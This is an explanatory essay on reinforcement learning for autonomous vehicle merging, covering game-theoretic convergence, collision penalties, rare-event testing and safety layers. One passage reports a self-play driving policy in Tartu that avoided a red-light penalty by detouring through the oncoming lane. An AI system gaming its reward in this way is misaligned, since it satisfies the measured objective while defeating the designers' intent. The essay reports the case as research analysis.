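Cars that choose their acceleration from a continuous range can cycle as well. In *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (2019), Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues studied games in which the next state depends linearly on the current state and the players' controls, and each player's cost is quadratic. With one player, policy gradient provably finds the best policy. With two players whose costs are exactly opposed, a version of it provably finds the equilibrium. Mazumdar and colleagues showed that no such guarantee holds in general for other combinations of costs, even if the players start very close to the equilibrium.

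The reason is that a joint update can shrink some deviations from the equilibrium and enlarge others. In one of their examples, the update has four characteristic directions, with eigenvalues of 10.88, 2.02, −0.21 and −0.06. With their step size of 0.05, each update multiplies a small deviation along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1-0.05\lambda$. A deviation along the first direction therefore shrinks by more than half, while one along the third grows by about 1 per cent. A random start almost certainly includes some deviation in a growing direction, so the players drift away from the equilibrium. In this example the players ended up in a repeating cycle, and even their average policies did not match the equilibrium. Such cycles can occur however small the steps are.

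To see how common the problem is, the researchers generated 1,000 two-player games from random matrices for each of many parameter settings. Depending on the setting, policy gradient would almost surely miss the equilibrium in 0 to 25 per cent of the games. The games were not drawn from traffic, so these percentages are not estimates for merging.

Convergence can depend on the order in which the vehicles update their policies. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2019) proves convergence for players who update in turn, as leader and follower. The proof also requires that one player's loss be exactly the other's gain, which isn't true of a merge because a collision harms both cars.

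### Self-play and shared networks

In *self-play*, a policy trains against copies of itself or against other policies that are learning at the same time. Researchers often combine it with *parameter sharing*, in which one network controls several vehicles and learns from the experience of all of them. Sharing speeds up training, but the network needs an input that identifies the vehicle it is controlling.

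Suppose two cars reach the merge point together. Each car gets a reward of 1 for entering alone, 0 for yielding and −9 for a collision. If one network drives both cars and its inputs don't distinguish them, both enter with the same probability $p$. The expected reward for entering is $(1-p)-9p=1-10p$, so training raises $p$ when it is below 0.1 and lowers it when it is above. The probability settles at 0.1, where the cars collide in 1 per cent of encounters and both yield in 81 per cent. With an extra input that identifies the ramp car, the network could learn to send one car first.

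Schester and Ortiz (2024), in *A Systematic Study of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied self-play with DDPG to ramp entry. They had previously studied two vehicles, which earlier theory showed cannot rule out every collision without coordination. The new study began with one merging car and two cars on the main road. In each episode, each main-road car held its speed, accelerated at random or used a second network that was also learning. Training ran for 2.5 million episodes, but the best policy appeared after 350,000, and the number of collisions in tests then fluctuated erratically. That policy had no collisions on ramps of 60 to 100 metres.

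Schester and Ortiz then added a second ramp car, driven by the same network as the ego vehicle. The best policy came after 4.3 million of 10 million episodes. The reward settled from about 7 million episodes, but only because both networks had learned to brake as hard as possible in every situation, which Schester and Ortiz call a local minimum. The flat reward curve therefore did not show that training had converged to a useful policy.

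On a 50-metre ramp, even the best policy collided in 60 per cent of tests in which the cars started 3 metres apart, although the researchers' reference calculation shows that ideal driving by both cars would avoid a collision. The published test of the larger scene covers only main-road cars that hold their speed or accelerate at random, so it does not show how the policy performs with the drivers that learned alongside it.

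Other researchers avoid conflicting goals by giving all the automated vehicles one shared reward. Bin Mohaya and Seiler (2026), in *Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control*, use QMIX, in which each vehicle has its own Q-values and an extra network combines them into a total during training. The total never falls when one vehicle's Q-value rises, so the vehicles maximise the total when each picks the action with its own highest Q-value. They write that this guarantees an optimal joint action, but the action is optimal only according to the learned total, which may be wrong.

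*Dual-Interaction-Aware Cooperative Control Strategy for Alleviating Mixed Traffic Congestion* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a multi-vehicle version of PPO. During training, a central critic receives information about the whole road, which makes the changing behaviour of the other learners easier to handle. After training, each car drives on its own observations. The simulated human drivers have varied styles and are not part of the cooperating team.

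### Games with a potential

A *Markov potential game* allows separate rewards but rules out endless cycling. It has a single function $\Phi$ of all the policies, called the potential, that tracks every vehicle's gains. Whenever one vehicle changes its policy and the others do not,

$$J_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-J_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})=\Phi(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-\Phi(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})$$

If every vehicle follows the gradient of its own reward, the vehicles together follow the gradient of $\Phi$. With small enough steps, $\Phi$ never falls, so the updates can't cycle.

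If a game has a potential $\Phi$ and the cars change their policies one at a time until all of them have their original policies again, $\Phi$ returns to its original value. The gains that the cars made from their own changes must therefore add up to zero. In the speed game, suppose both cars start at high speed. The ramp car gains 1 by switching to low, and then the main-road car gains 1 by doing the same. The ramp car then gains 1 by returning to high, and the main-road car gains 1 by following again. Both cars are back at high speed, but the gains add up to 4, so the game has no potential.

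Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, proved a convergence theorem for games that do have one. It assumes finitely many states and actions, exact gradients, and a separate probability for each action in each state. For $n$ vehicles with at most $A$ actions each, the step size is

$$\eta=\frac{(1-\gamma)^3}{2n\gamma A}$$

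Zhang, Ren and Li proved that the most any vehicle could gain by changing its policy alone shrinks to zero as learning continues. Within a number of steps proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, the vehicles reach at least one set of policies where this gain is at most $\varepsilon$. For nine vehicles with seven actions each and a discount factor of 0.99, the step size is about 8 billionths.

According to Zhang, Ren and Li, when vehicles learn separately, the number of steps they need grows with the sum of their actions, here 63. For a central learner, it grows with the number of combinations of those actions, here about 40 million. However, the central learner provably finds the best joint policy, while the separate learners find only some equilibrium.

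A game whose rewards have a potential in each state is not necessarily a Markov potential game. Leonardos and colleagues give an example with two players and two states. Whatever the players do, one earns 2 in the first state and the other earns 2 in the second. But their actions decide which state comes next, and each player can counter any fixed action the other chooses. The game therefore has no equilibrium in fixed actions, whereas every Markov potential game has one. A merge raises the same difficulty, because each car's acceleration affects the situation all the cars face next.

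### Do driving rewards have a potential?

Yan and Liu (2026), in *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, object to a common reward because independently owned cars have different goals. They propose conditions under which separate driving rewards form a Markov potential game. Each vehicle's reward has the form

$$r_i=\alpha_i\,r_i^{\text{self}}(s_i,a_i)+\sum_{j\ne i}\beta_{ij}\,r_{ij}(s_i,s_j,a_i,a_j)$$

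The first term depends only on the vehicle's own motion, such as how far it is from its desired speed. The other terms concern pairs of vehicles and must be symmetric, so that $r_{ij}=r_{ji}$. A collision penalty that is the same for both cars qualifies. The final condition is that each vehicle's next state depends only on its own state and action. The proposed potential is the expected discounted sum of

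$$\phi=\sum_i\alpha_i\,r_i^{\text{self}}+\sum_{j<i}\beta_{ij}\,r_{ij}$$

which counts each pair once.

When one car changes its policy, the change in its reward also appears in this sum. The proof must then show that the rest of the sum, which concerns only the other cars, stays the same. Yan and Liu argue that it does because the other cars' trajectories are unaffected. That would be true if the other cars ignored the one that changed, but the paper defines a policy as a function of the state of all vehicles, and its trained network takes as input the distance and relative speed of the cars ahead and behind.

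A car that brakes when another comes close shows the problem. Suppose the ramp car earns 1 by coming close to the main-road car, because that keeps it nearer to its desired speed. The main-road car can adopt a rule to brake at 2 m/s² when this happens, which costs it 4 under the paper's comfort penalty, the square of the acceleration. Both rewards depend only on each car's own motion. Now apply the test, again ignoring discounting:

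| Change of policy | Gain of the car that changes |
|---|---|
| The ramp car comes close | +1 |
| The main-road car adopts the braking rule | −4 |
| The ramp car hangs back again | −1 |
| The main-road car drops the rule | 0 |

The gains add up to −4 instead of 0, so the game has no potential even though it meets the stated conditions.

In this example the two cars would still settle, since one always gains by coming close and the other never gains by braking. In the speed game, however, gradient learning can circle forever without settling, even though the game meets every condition in the theorem. The penalty for braking depends only on the braking car, the collision penalty is symmetric, and each car's speed depends only on its own action.

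The proof works for cars that act only on their own position and speed, but such a car could not respond to a closing gap.

The training set-up links the cars in other ways too. A main-road car may use only accelerations that keep its time to collision with its neighbours above 3 seconds, and a collision between any two cars ends the episode for all of them.

### Must the pair weights be symmetric?

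The theorem allows any weights $\beta_{ij}$, but its potential can include only one weight per pair. Suppose two cars each decide whether to enter, and the penalty for a collision is 10, which the first car weights by 1 and the second by 2. Starting with neither car entering, the first enters, the second enters, the first withdraws, and then the second withdraws. The gains to the car that moves are 0, −20, +10 and 0, which add up to −10 rather than zero, so the test fails.

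With two cars, unequal weights are easy to fix. Halving the second car's whole reward makes them equal without changing which policies that car prefers. Leonardos and colleagues call such a game a *weighted* Markov potential game and show that their convergence result still holds for it.

Rescaling can fail with three cars. Suppose the first car weights a collision with the second twice as heavily as the second does, the second does the same with the third, and the third with the first. Equalising the first pair's weights means doubling the second car's reward, and equalising the next pair's means multiplying the third car's by four. Equalising the last pair's would then mean multiplying the first car's reward by eight, but the first two steps require it to stay unchanged. The theorem therefore needs weights that are symmetric or can be made symmetric by rescaling.

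### Nine vehicles on one ramp

Yan and Liu simulated one ramp car, four cars ahead of it on the main road and four behind. Each car controls only its acceleration, which can reach 9.81 m/s² in either direction. The rewards favour a speed of 15 m/s, gentle acceleration, a long time to collision within a lane, and different arrival times at the merge point for cars in different lanes. One network controls all nine cars, with extra inputs that identify each car and its lane.

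The tabular convergence theorem does not cover this network, because its inputs and actions are continuous and all nine cars share its weights. Even with the corrected conditions, convergence would need a new proof.

The algorithm also adjusts the nine cars' shared weights to raise $\Phi$ directly, rather than letting each car pursue its own reward. This keeps separate learners from working against each other, but a maximum of $\Phi$ need not be a Nash equilibrium if $\Phi$ is not a true potential. A change to the shared weights also changes all nine policies at once, whereas an equilibrium requires that no car could gain by changing alone. One could test this directly by freezing the policies of eight cars and retraining the ninth on its own reward to see whether it gains. Yan and Liu instead present training curves that flatten out, averaged over five seeds.

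They tested the ramp car in 500 random scenarios with three kinds of surrounding traffic. For comparison, they trained a single learner with the same reward and number of seeds among cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). The table gives averages over the five seeds.

| Surrounding cars | Training | Collisions per 500 | Mean speed (m/s) | Mean jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | Nine cars | 0 | 11.0 | 0.25 |
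| Trained network | One car | 0 | 12.0 | 11.22 |
| IDM | Nine cars | 0 | 5.7 | 2.26 |
| IDM | One car | 0 | 9.7 | 9.76 |
| Constant speed | Nine cars | 15.4 | 1.8 | 0.04 |
| Constant speed | One car | 15.6 | 2.1 | 1.12 |

Yan and Liu conclude that multi-agent training gives better safety, citing its lower collision rates. In these simulations the two methods' collision rates differ only in constant-speed traffic, where the totals over all five seeds are 77 and 78 collisions in 2,500 runs. Training with nine cars improved comfort much more clearly, reducing jerk by at least three quarters in every kind of traffic, although the ramp car also drove more slowly.

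A test on recorded traffic from Interstate 80, part of the NGSIM collection, gives stronger evidence for multi-agent training. The nine-car policy had no collisions in 100 scenarios, while the single learner averaged 3.6 over five seeds, or 18 collisions in 500 runs. Chance in the scenarios alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference. However, the paper gives only the average over seeds, so one badly trained policy could account for all 18 collisions. The human drivers in the recordings had no collisions either, but this is weak evidence of human safety because the scenarios come from merges that people had completed. The surrounding cars may also have been replays that could not react.

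### An equilibrium can be unsafe

Cars at a Nash equilibrium can still collide. In the game with the shared network, it is an equilibrium for each car to enter with a probability of 0.1, and the cars then collide in 1 per cent of encounters. If the penalty for a collision were only 1, as in Bouton and colleagues' reward, each car would enter with a probability of 0.5 and they would collide in 25 per cent of encounters.

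The same game has two equilibria without collisions. In one the ramp car always goes first, and in the other the main-road car does. Cars with separate policies are likely to reach one of these, because the game is a potential game. Zhang, Ren and Li proved that in such games, learning is unstable near an equilibrium where every car randomizes over all its actions, and stable near one where any car that changed its policy alone would do worse. The starting policies influence which equilibrium the cars reach.

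Human drivers may follow neither pattern. Yan and Liu describe traffic at a Nash equilibrium as the ideal case in which all vehicles are perfectly rational, but real drivers differ in how readily they yield and do not act on the designer's reward function. A policy trained among vehicles that make room may merge in front of a driver who does not. In the constant-speed test, where the other cars never reacted, about 3 per cent of merges ended in a collision.

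Learned policies can also be incompatible. One company's cars might learn that the ramp car goes first, and another's that the main-road car does. Cars from the same company would merge without colliding, but if a ramp car from the first company met a main-road car from the second, neither would yield.

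## Would convergence make a merging policy safe?

In the toy merge, Q-learning with a table converges to a policy that crashes in 2 per cent of its merges. Further training can't lower this risk, because the policy already maximises expected reward when a successful merge is worth 10 points and a collision is worth −100.

### Choosing the collision penalty

The designer can raise the cost of a collision from 100 to some higher amount $C$. Merging is then worth

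$$Q^*(\text{merge})=0.98\times10-0.02\,C$$

A car that waits forever loses 1 at every step, which adds up to −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10 with the discount factor of 0.9. Merging and waiting have equal value when $C$ is 990. The best policy merges at once and crashes 2 per cent of the time if $C$ is below 990, and never merges if $C$ is above it. Changing the penalty cannot make the car merge more carefully, because every gap in the toy merge is equally dangerous.

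A penalty can improve safety when gaps differ. Suppose one gap in ten is wide and carries a crash risk of 0.01 per cent, while the others carry a risk of 2 per cent. If the car can tell them apart, the best policy takes the first gap when the penalty is below about 518, waits for a wide gap when it is between 518 and 199,990, and never merges when it is higher. The right penalty depends on the risks in the traffic, which a designer rarely knows in advance.

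Published penalties tend to be far too small. Knox and colleagues compared a drive that ends in a crash halfway with leaving the car parked. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation, seven gave the drive that crashed the higher total. They also calculated how often a car could crash before leaving it parked would score higher. Even under the strictest of the nine, the car could crash 2,000 times as often as they estimated a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 would.

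A large penalty makes a policy more likely to learn only to stand still, so Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

A better learner can also exploit an error in the reward more fully. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies with PPO on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and penalised them for crossing a stop line at a red light. The line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the car could avoid the penalty by driving around it in the oncoming lane. They inspected 110 red-light violations by one policy and attributed about 16 per cent of them to this loophole. Convergence would not remove the loophole, because the reward doesn't penalise the detour.

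### Learning from accidents that hardly ever happen

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, argued that maximising an average reward cannot ensure safety without making learning extremely noisy. In their model, a manoeuvre without an accident earns a total between −1 and 1, and an accident earns $-r$. If the accident probability $p$ is one in a billion and $r$ is 1,000, accidents lower the average reward by only a millionth. A reckless policy could easily make up for that by completing slightly more manoeuvres. To keep the accident probability below $p$, the designer must make $r$ much larger than $1/p$, which is a billion here.

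Such a penalty dominates the variance of the total reward $R$:

$$\operatorname{Var}[R]\approx p\,r^2$$

When $r$ is 10 billion, the standard deviation is about 316,000, while the total rewards of accident-free manoeuvres differ by at most 2. Estimating the average reward to within about 1 would take roughly 100 billion episodes. Policy-gradient methods usually reduce noise by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the usual reward. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this only shifts the problem to the baseline, which becomes equally hard to estimate.

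An accident with probability $p$ also takes $1/p$ episodes on average to appear. Their example manoeuvre, a double merge in which cars from two roads may cross to each other's side, lasts about 25 seconds, so a billion of them would take nearly 800 years. This limit applies to any algorithm that learns from ordinary episodes, including Q-learning with a table. The convergence theorem guarantees the right values only in the long run, and here the table would not reflect any accident for centuries of driving.

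Fast simulators have made such numbers less daunting. One of Sisask and colleagues' policies trained on 630 years of driving in 8 to 10 days on a single graphics processor. Even so, a one-in-a-billion accident would have occurred less than once, on average, in that much double merging.

The penalty also does not always have to be enormous. In the example with two kinds of gap, a penalty of 518 was enough to reduce the crash risk to 0.01 per cent, although $1/p$ is 10,000 at that risk. The penalty has to be much larger than $1/p$ only when the car must reject options that are almost as safe as the target.

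Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that a separate, non-learned planner should enforce hard safety constraints. They tried this on the double merge in a simulator but reported no collision rate, and they call the test a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment.

### Producing accidents on purpose

A simulator doesn't have to produce accidents as rarely as real traffic does. It can make dangerous behaviour common and then give each accident a smaller weight to compensate, a method called *importance sampling*. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) uses an estimate of this form for the crash probability:

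$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,[\text{crash in episode } x_i]$$

Here $P(x)$ is the probability of an episode in ordinary traffic and $q(x)$ is its probability in the altered simulator. If accidents happen in half of the altered episodes in the 2016 example, each accident has a weight of two billionths and contributes −20 to the average instead of −10 billion. The standard deviation falls from 316,000 to about 11.

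In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated drivers to cause crashes with an automated vehicle under test. Ordinary PPO made no progress on this task, but PPO learned well when the researchers dropped the 99.3 per cent of steps that were not safety-critical. In a test over 400 metres of a two-lane highway, the vehicle crashed in about one run in 6.3 million in ordinary simulated traffic and in one in 312 among the trained drivers. After weighting, the results from the runs with trained drivers agreed with the ordinary crash rate, and reaching a set precision took about 91,000 of these runs, compared with 190 million in ordinary traffic.

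A theorem in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) helps explain why dropping data works. If only one record in a million carries information about safety, the rest add noise to the updates without changing their average. Removing them cuts the variance at least a million-fold, provided the updates are about equally noisy for both kinds of record. The remaining data must include near misses as well as crashes, so the policy can also learn what prevents a crash.

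Feng and colleagues used their trained drivers to test a vehicle, but hard scenarios can also train the ego vehicle's own policy. In an example from *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2024), a model trained only on real driving data brakes too late when another car cuts in, while one also trained on deliberately difficult scenarios stops in time.

Liu and Feng point out that the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of variables that describe the traffic. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) warns that some episodes can have a weight of practically zero. Computing the weights also requires a correct $P(x)$, so the designer must already know how often real drivers behave dangerously.

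The 2016 argument is therefore strong against learning only from ordinary traffic and much weaker against learning in simulators that generate accidents. Weighting accidents correctly improves the estimate of the average reward, but the policy with the highest average reward can still crash, as it does in the toy merge.

### Safe driving without a converged policy

Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019) showed in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* that a car can drive safely without a converged policy. Their simulated car turns left at an intersection without traffic lights, where it may meet another car, a pedestrian or both. It can brake at 4 or 2 m/s², hold its speed or accelerate at 2 m/s².

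Before any training, the researchers divided positions and speeds into a grid and calculated the highest possible probability of completing the turn without a collision after each action:

$$P(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\Pr(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}P(s',a')$$

This probability is 1 at the goal and 0 after a collision. An action belongs to the verified set if its probability exceeds 0.9999. If no action qualifies, the car takes the safest one. When another car and a pedestrian are both present, the car uses only actions that qualify for each of them separately, and brakes hard if there are none.

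The researchers ran 10,000 simulations of each scenario. Their learned policies used deep Q-learning and trained for a million steps.

| How the car chose its actions | Collisions, pedestrian only | Collisions, car only | Collisions, both | Average steps, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the verified set | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 87.3 |
| Learned, within the verified set | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 28.5 |
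| Learned, without the set | 0.63% | 0.20% | 0.96% | 22.2 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.05% | 2.18% | 3.62% | 42.1 |

The car that chose at random had learned nothing, so its safety cannot have come from convergence of a policy. Training made the turn about three times as fast without adding any collisions. The neural network therefore doesn't need to converge for the method to work, but the safety check does. It finds the verified set with a table calculation, which converges because the grid is small enough.

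Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues tried collision penalties from 1 to 5 without the verified set, with a reward of 1 for completing the turn. With a penalty of 5, the car never left its starting position. In the toy merge, never merging is the best policy when the penalty is above 990, but staying put here was a failure of learning. A turn with a 0.01 per cent risk of collision would still have earned almost 1, and the verified set shows that such turns existed, so a perfect learner would have made one.

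The paper says the trained policy meets the 99.99 per cent requirement, but the calculation does not quite prove this. It assumes the car takes the safest actions after the current one. A car that keeps choosing riskier actions from the set could run a risk of nearly 0.01 per cent at every step, which adds up to almost 0.9 per cent over 87 steps. The calculation also assumes the car knows which way the other driver intends to go. At a merge, the car would need to know whether a driver will yield, and it usually has to guess.

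### What does a test without collisions show?

If a policy collides with probability $p$ in each merge, the probability of $n$ independent merges without a collision is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5 per cent when $p$ is about $3/n$, so after $n$ merges without a collision, $3/n$ is a 95 per cent upper bound on the collision rate. For the verified set, 10,000 runs without a collision give a bound of 0.03 per cent, three times the risk the researchers had specified.

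Smaller tests put a much looser bound on the collision rate. Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, tested a freeway policy with and without added safety rules in four traffic conditions, with 100 runs each. The policy collided in 2 to 4 per cent of runs without the rules and in none with them. A single set of 100 runs without collisions is compatible with a collision rate of 3 per cent, so it proves little. Across all four conditions, however, there were 11 collisions in 400 runs without the rules and none in 400 with them, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

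Comparing such bounds with human driving requires matching units. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States, and Feng and colleagues give almost the same rate, 1.9 crashes per million miles. Over 400 metres, roughly the length of a merge with its approach, this rate gives a crash probability of about one in two million.

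| Merges without a collision | Highest compatible collision rate | Multiple of the average human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 60,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 12,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 600 |
| 6 million | 0.00005% | 1 |

The comparison is rough because the human rate in the table is too low for two reasons. Merging is probably more dangerous than average driving, and simulators count light contacts that nobody would report to the police. The 2025 paper also cites one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco, and showing that a policy matches even that rate would take about 186,000 merges without a collision. Fatal crashes are far rarer. Liu and Feng put them at about one per 100 million miles for human drivers, or one per 400 million stretches of 400 metres.

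The bound holds only if the policy stays fixed during the test and the scenarios represent the traffic it will meet. If researchers test several policies and report the one that didn't crash, the bound is too optimistic.

A test car that merged 100 times a day would need 164 years to complete six million merges. At 25 seconds each, that many merges would take less than five years of simulated driving, and the smaller of Sisask and colleagues' two training runs simulated 57 years of driving in 8 to 10 days. Tests of 500 or 1,000 merges could therefore be much larger, at least in simulators that don't render images.

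### The gap between simulated and real drivers

Running more simulated merges cannot reveal a danger that the simulator leaves out. Suppose one real driver in 10,000 speeds up at the last moment to close the gap, but simulated drivers never do. If a tenth of these cases end in a collision, the policy could pass six million simulated merges and still crash on the road at 20 times the average human rate. Liu and Feng put the probability of safety-critical behaviour at around one in a million, so a small absolute error in a driver model can be a large relative error.

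Some driver models leave such behaviour out by design. Makantasis and colleagues switched on all of SUMO's safety mechanisms for the surrounding cars, so that only the ego vehicle could cause a collision. This makes it easy to assign blame but excludes other drivers' mistakes from the test.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports collision rates for the same policies among rule-based cars and, apparently, among recorded human drivers. The rate was higher among the recorded drivers for eight of nine training set-ups, in one case 10.2 per cent compared with 9.0 per cent. The differences are mostly small, and if the recorded cars could not react, that alone might explain them.

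The vehicle itself also behaves differently outside its training simulator. Sisask and colleagues' policies made no meaningful progress in the CARLA simulator until training included random errors of up to 10 per cent in steering and acceleration. Feng and colleagues partly addressed this problem by driving a real automated car on test tracks, but the traffic around it was virtual and its behaviour still came from a model.

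### Which dangers would a perfect learner remove?

An algorithm that always found the exact optimum for its reward in its simulator would not forget dangers, as neural networks can. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) describes how dangerous states disappear from a deep Q-network's training data once the policy avoids them. The network then forgets that they are dangerous, and the policy visits them again. A table of Q-values would keep its entries for those states unchanged.

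*Trial without Error* (2017) measured a similar effect in the video game Pong. After the network had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and 0.3 as training continued. A merging policy with this problem could be safe or dangerous depending on when its designers stopped training it.

Makantasis and colleagues compared a learned policy with an optimal one. They simplified the freeway so that the other cars kept their lanes and speeds, which let them compute the optimal policy by dynamic programming. Across 400 runs, the optimal policy had no collisions and the learned policy had two, both in traffic twice as dense as in training. That difference could be due to chance. In the dense traffic, the optimal policy also kept the car at its desired speed 72 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for the learned policy.

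The lack of convergence is therefore one reason to add a safety layer. The layer can block an action whose Q-value is wrong because the network had too little data or because later training overwrote what it had learned about a danger. This reason would be much weaker if a convergence proof covered the trained network and training ran long enough to come close to the optimum.

Even a perfectly trained policy would exploit any loophole in the reward and take any risk that it makes worthwhile. The policy would be optimal only for the simulated drivers, and it would still have to guess whether a real driver means to yield. A safety layer can reduce these dangers if its assumptions differ from those used in training. But Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues calculated their verified set from a model of the same simulated road users they used in the tests. A real driver who behaved in a way the model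 rules out could cause both the policy and the safety check to fail.

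## How can a safety layer block or replace an unsafe decision?

Many merging policies choose from a short list of options, such as going faster, going slower, keeping speed and changing lane. With so few options, a safety layer can check each one before the car acts. An *action mask* removes the unsafe options from the list before the policy chooses. Other layers let the policy choose first and replace a choice that fails the check. (A policy that outputs a continuous acceleration has no list to shorten and needs a different kind of correction.)

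Any such check needs a model of how the traffic can move and an exact definition of safety. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, warns that if the definition is badly chosen, standing still may be the only action that passes. She also explains that most checks run during the drive because they then only have to cover the present situation. Verifying a trained policy in advance means covering every traffic situation it could meet, and repeating the verification after each change to the policy.

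### The safe following distance

The most common check is whether the ego vehicle could still stop if the car in front braked as hard as possible. Let the ego vehicle drive at $v_e$ and the leader at $v_l$, and suppose both can brake at $a$. The leader stops after $v_l^2/2a$. The ego vehicle first holds its speed for a reaction time $t_r$ and then brakes, so it needs $v_e t_r+v_e^2/2a$. The gap has to cover the difference:

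$$d_{\text{safe}}=v_e t_r+\frac{v_e^2-v_l^2}{2a}$$

Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 25 m/s, 30 metres behind a leader at 20 m/s. The reaction time is 0.5 seconds and both cars can brake at 6 m/s². The ego vehicle needs 64.6 metres to stop and the leader needs 33.3, so the safe distance is the difference, 31.25 metres. The gap is 1.25 metres too short, so the safety layer masks the "faster" action.

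Keeping the same speed doesn't help either, because the gap shrinks by 5 metres every second. The June 2026 system by Yan and colleagues removes both "faster" and "keep speed" when the gap ahead is unsafe. The car can then only slow down or, if there is room, change lane.

The layer's decision depends heavily on the assumed numbers. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, by Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, uses the same formula with a reaction time of 0.32 seconds and braking at 11.5 m/s². This gives a safe distance of only 17.8 metres, so the 30-metre gap passes easily. If a wet road limited both cars' braking to 6 m/s², the safe distance would actually be 26.8 metres, and a car that had kept only 17.8 would hit the leader in an emergency stop. Sensor errors can also change the decision. If the ego vehicle in the first example measured the leader's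 speed as 21 m/s instead of 20, the required distance would fall to 27.8 metres and the layer would allow "faster".

Comparing stopping points can underestimate the safe distance when the ego vehicle can brake harder than the leader. Suppose the leader can brake at only 4 m/s². Comparing stopping points then gives a safe distance of 14.6 metres. But the cars are closest after four seconds, when both are still moving at 4 m/s, and by then the ego vehicle has gained 15.25 metres on the leader. Yan and colleagues have a separate formula for this case. As printed, it subtracts a term it should add, and gives a negative distance here. This may be a misprint, and it makes no difference if all cars brake equally hard.

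When merging, the ego vehicle needs a safe distance to both the car in front and the car behind. If it enters at 20 m/s between cars driving at 25 m/s, the formula requires no minimum distance in front but 31.25 metres behind, so with its own length of 5 metres it needs a gap of about 36 metres. If it matches the traffic at 25 m/s, it needs 12.5 metres on each side, or a gap of 30 metres in all. These figures assume a reaction time of half a second, which is quick for the human who is usually driving the car behind. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the distance required behind at matched speed rises from 12.5 to 37.5 metres.

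Once the layer knows which actions are unsafe, it masks them. A deep Q-network then takes the allowed action with the highest Q-value. If a policy network outputs probabilities, the layer sets the probabilities of unsafe actions to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. For example, a policy might give 0.5 to "faster", 0.3 to "keep speed" and 0.2 to "slower". If the layer masks only "faster", "keep speed" rises to 0.6 and "slower" to 0.4. A mask can also enforce traffic rules. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one, tested on highway merging, that forbids overtaking on the right and cutting off faster traffic.

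### Checking against every possible movement

The safe following distance deals with one danger, a leader that brakes. *Set-based prediction* covers many more, because it calculates every position that another car could reach. In 2020, Krasowski, Wang and Althoff used it to protect a PPO policy that changes lanes on a highway. Their safety layer works as follows:

1. It removes options that would take the car off the road.
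2. For each nearby car, it calculates the whole area that the car could occupy at each moment, given its physical limits and traffic rules such as the ban on driving backwards.
3. For each remaining option, it plans a trajectory for the ego vehicle of up to 2.7 seconds and adds full braking at the end.
4. An option passes if the ego vehicle's area never overlaps with another car's and the ego vehicle ends in a state from which it can stay safe indefinitely.
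5. The policy chooses among the options that passed. If there are none, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre.

The car never drives the added braking trajectory, which is used only for the check. The fail-safe manoeuvre is a form of adaptive cruise control that keeps the car in its lane at a safe distance. It has its own safety proof, which holds beyond the 2.7 seconds of the plan.

The possible positions spread out quickly. Suppose two cars drive at the same speed with 50 metres of clear road between them. The front car might brake at 6 m/s² and the rear car might accelerate at 3 m/s², so after $t$ seconds the space that is certain to be free is

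$$50-\tfrac12(6+3)\,t^2$$

This leaves 32 metres after two seconds, 17 metres after 2.7 seconds and nothing after 3.3 seconds. In reality the space would probably stay close to 50 metres. A car that relies on this check will therefore reject many gaps that human drivers would use.

Krasowski and colleagues trained and tested their policies on recordings of German highways, in scenarios of about 12 seconds. The goal was to reach the place where a recorded car had ended up. They tried a simple network and one with memory (an LSTM).

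| Policy | Collisions | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network, no safety layer | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| Simple network with safety layer | 0.0% | 75.4% |
| LSTM, no safety layer | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| LSTM with safety layer | 0.0% | 87.5% |

The layer prevented all collisions that the ego vehicle would have caused, but the car reached its goal less often. Krasowski and colleagues say that the protected car drove more cautiously than normal drivers, especially in dense traffic. They left out scenarios in which another car caused the collision, for instance by hitting the ego vehicle from behind, because the other cars were recorded and could not react. The 2018 rear-end collision with Apple's test car might have been left out for the same reason.

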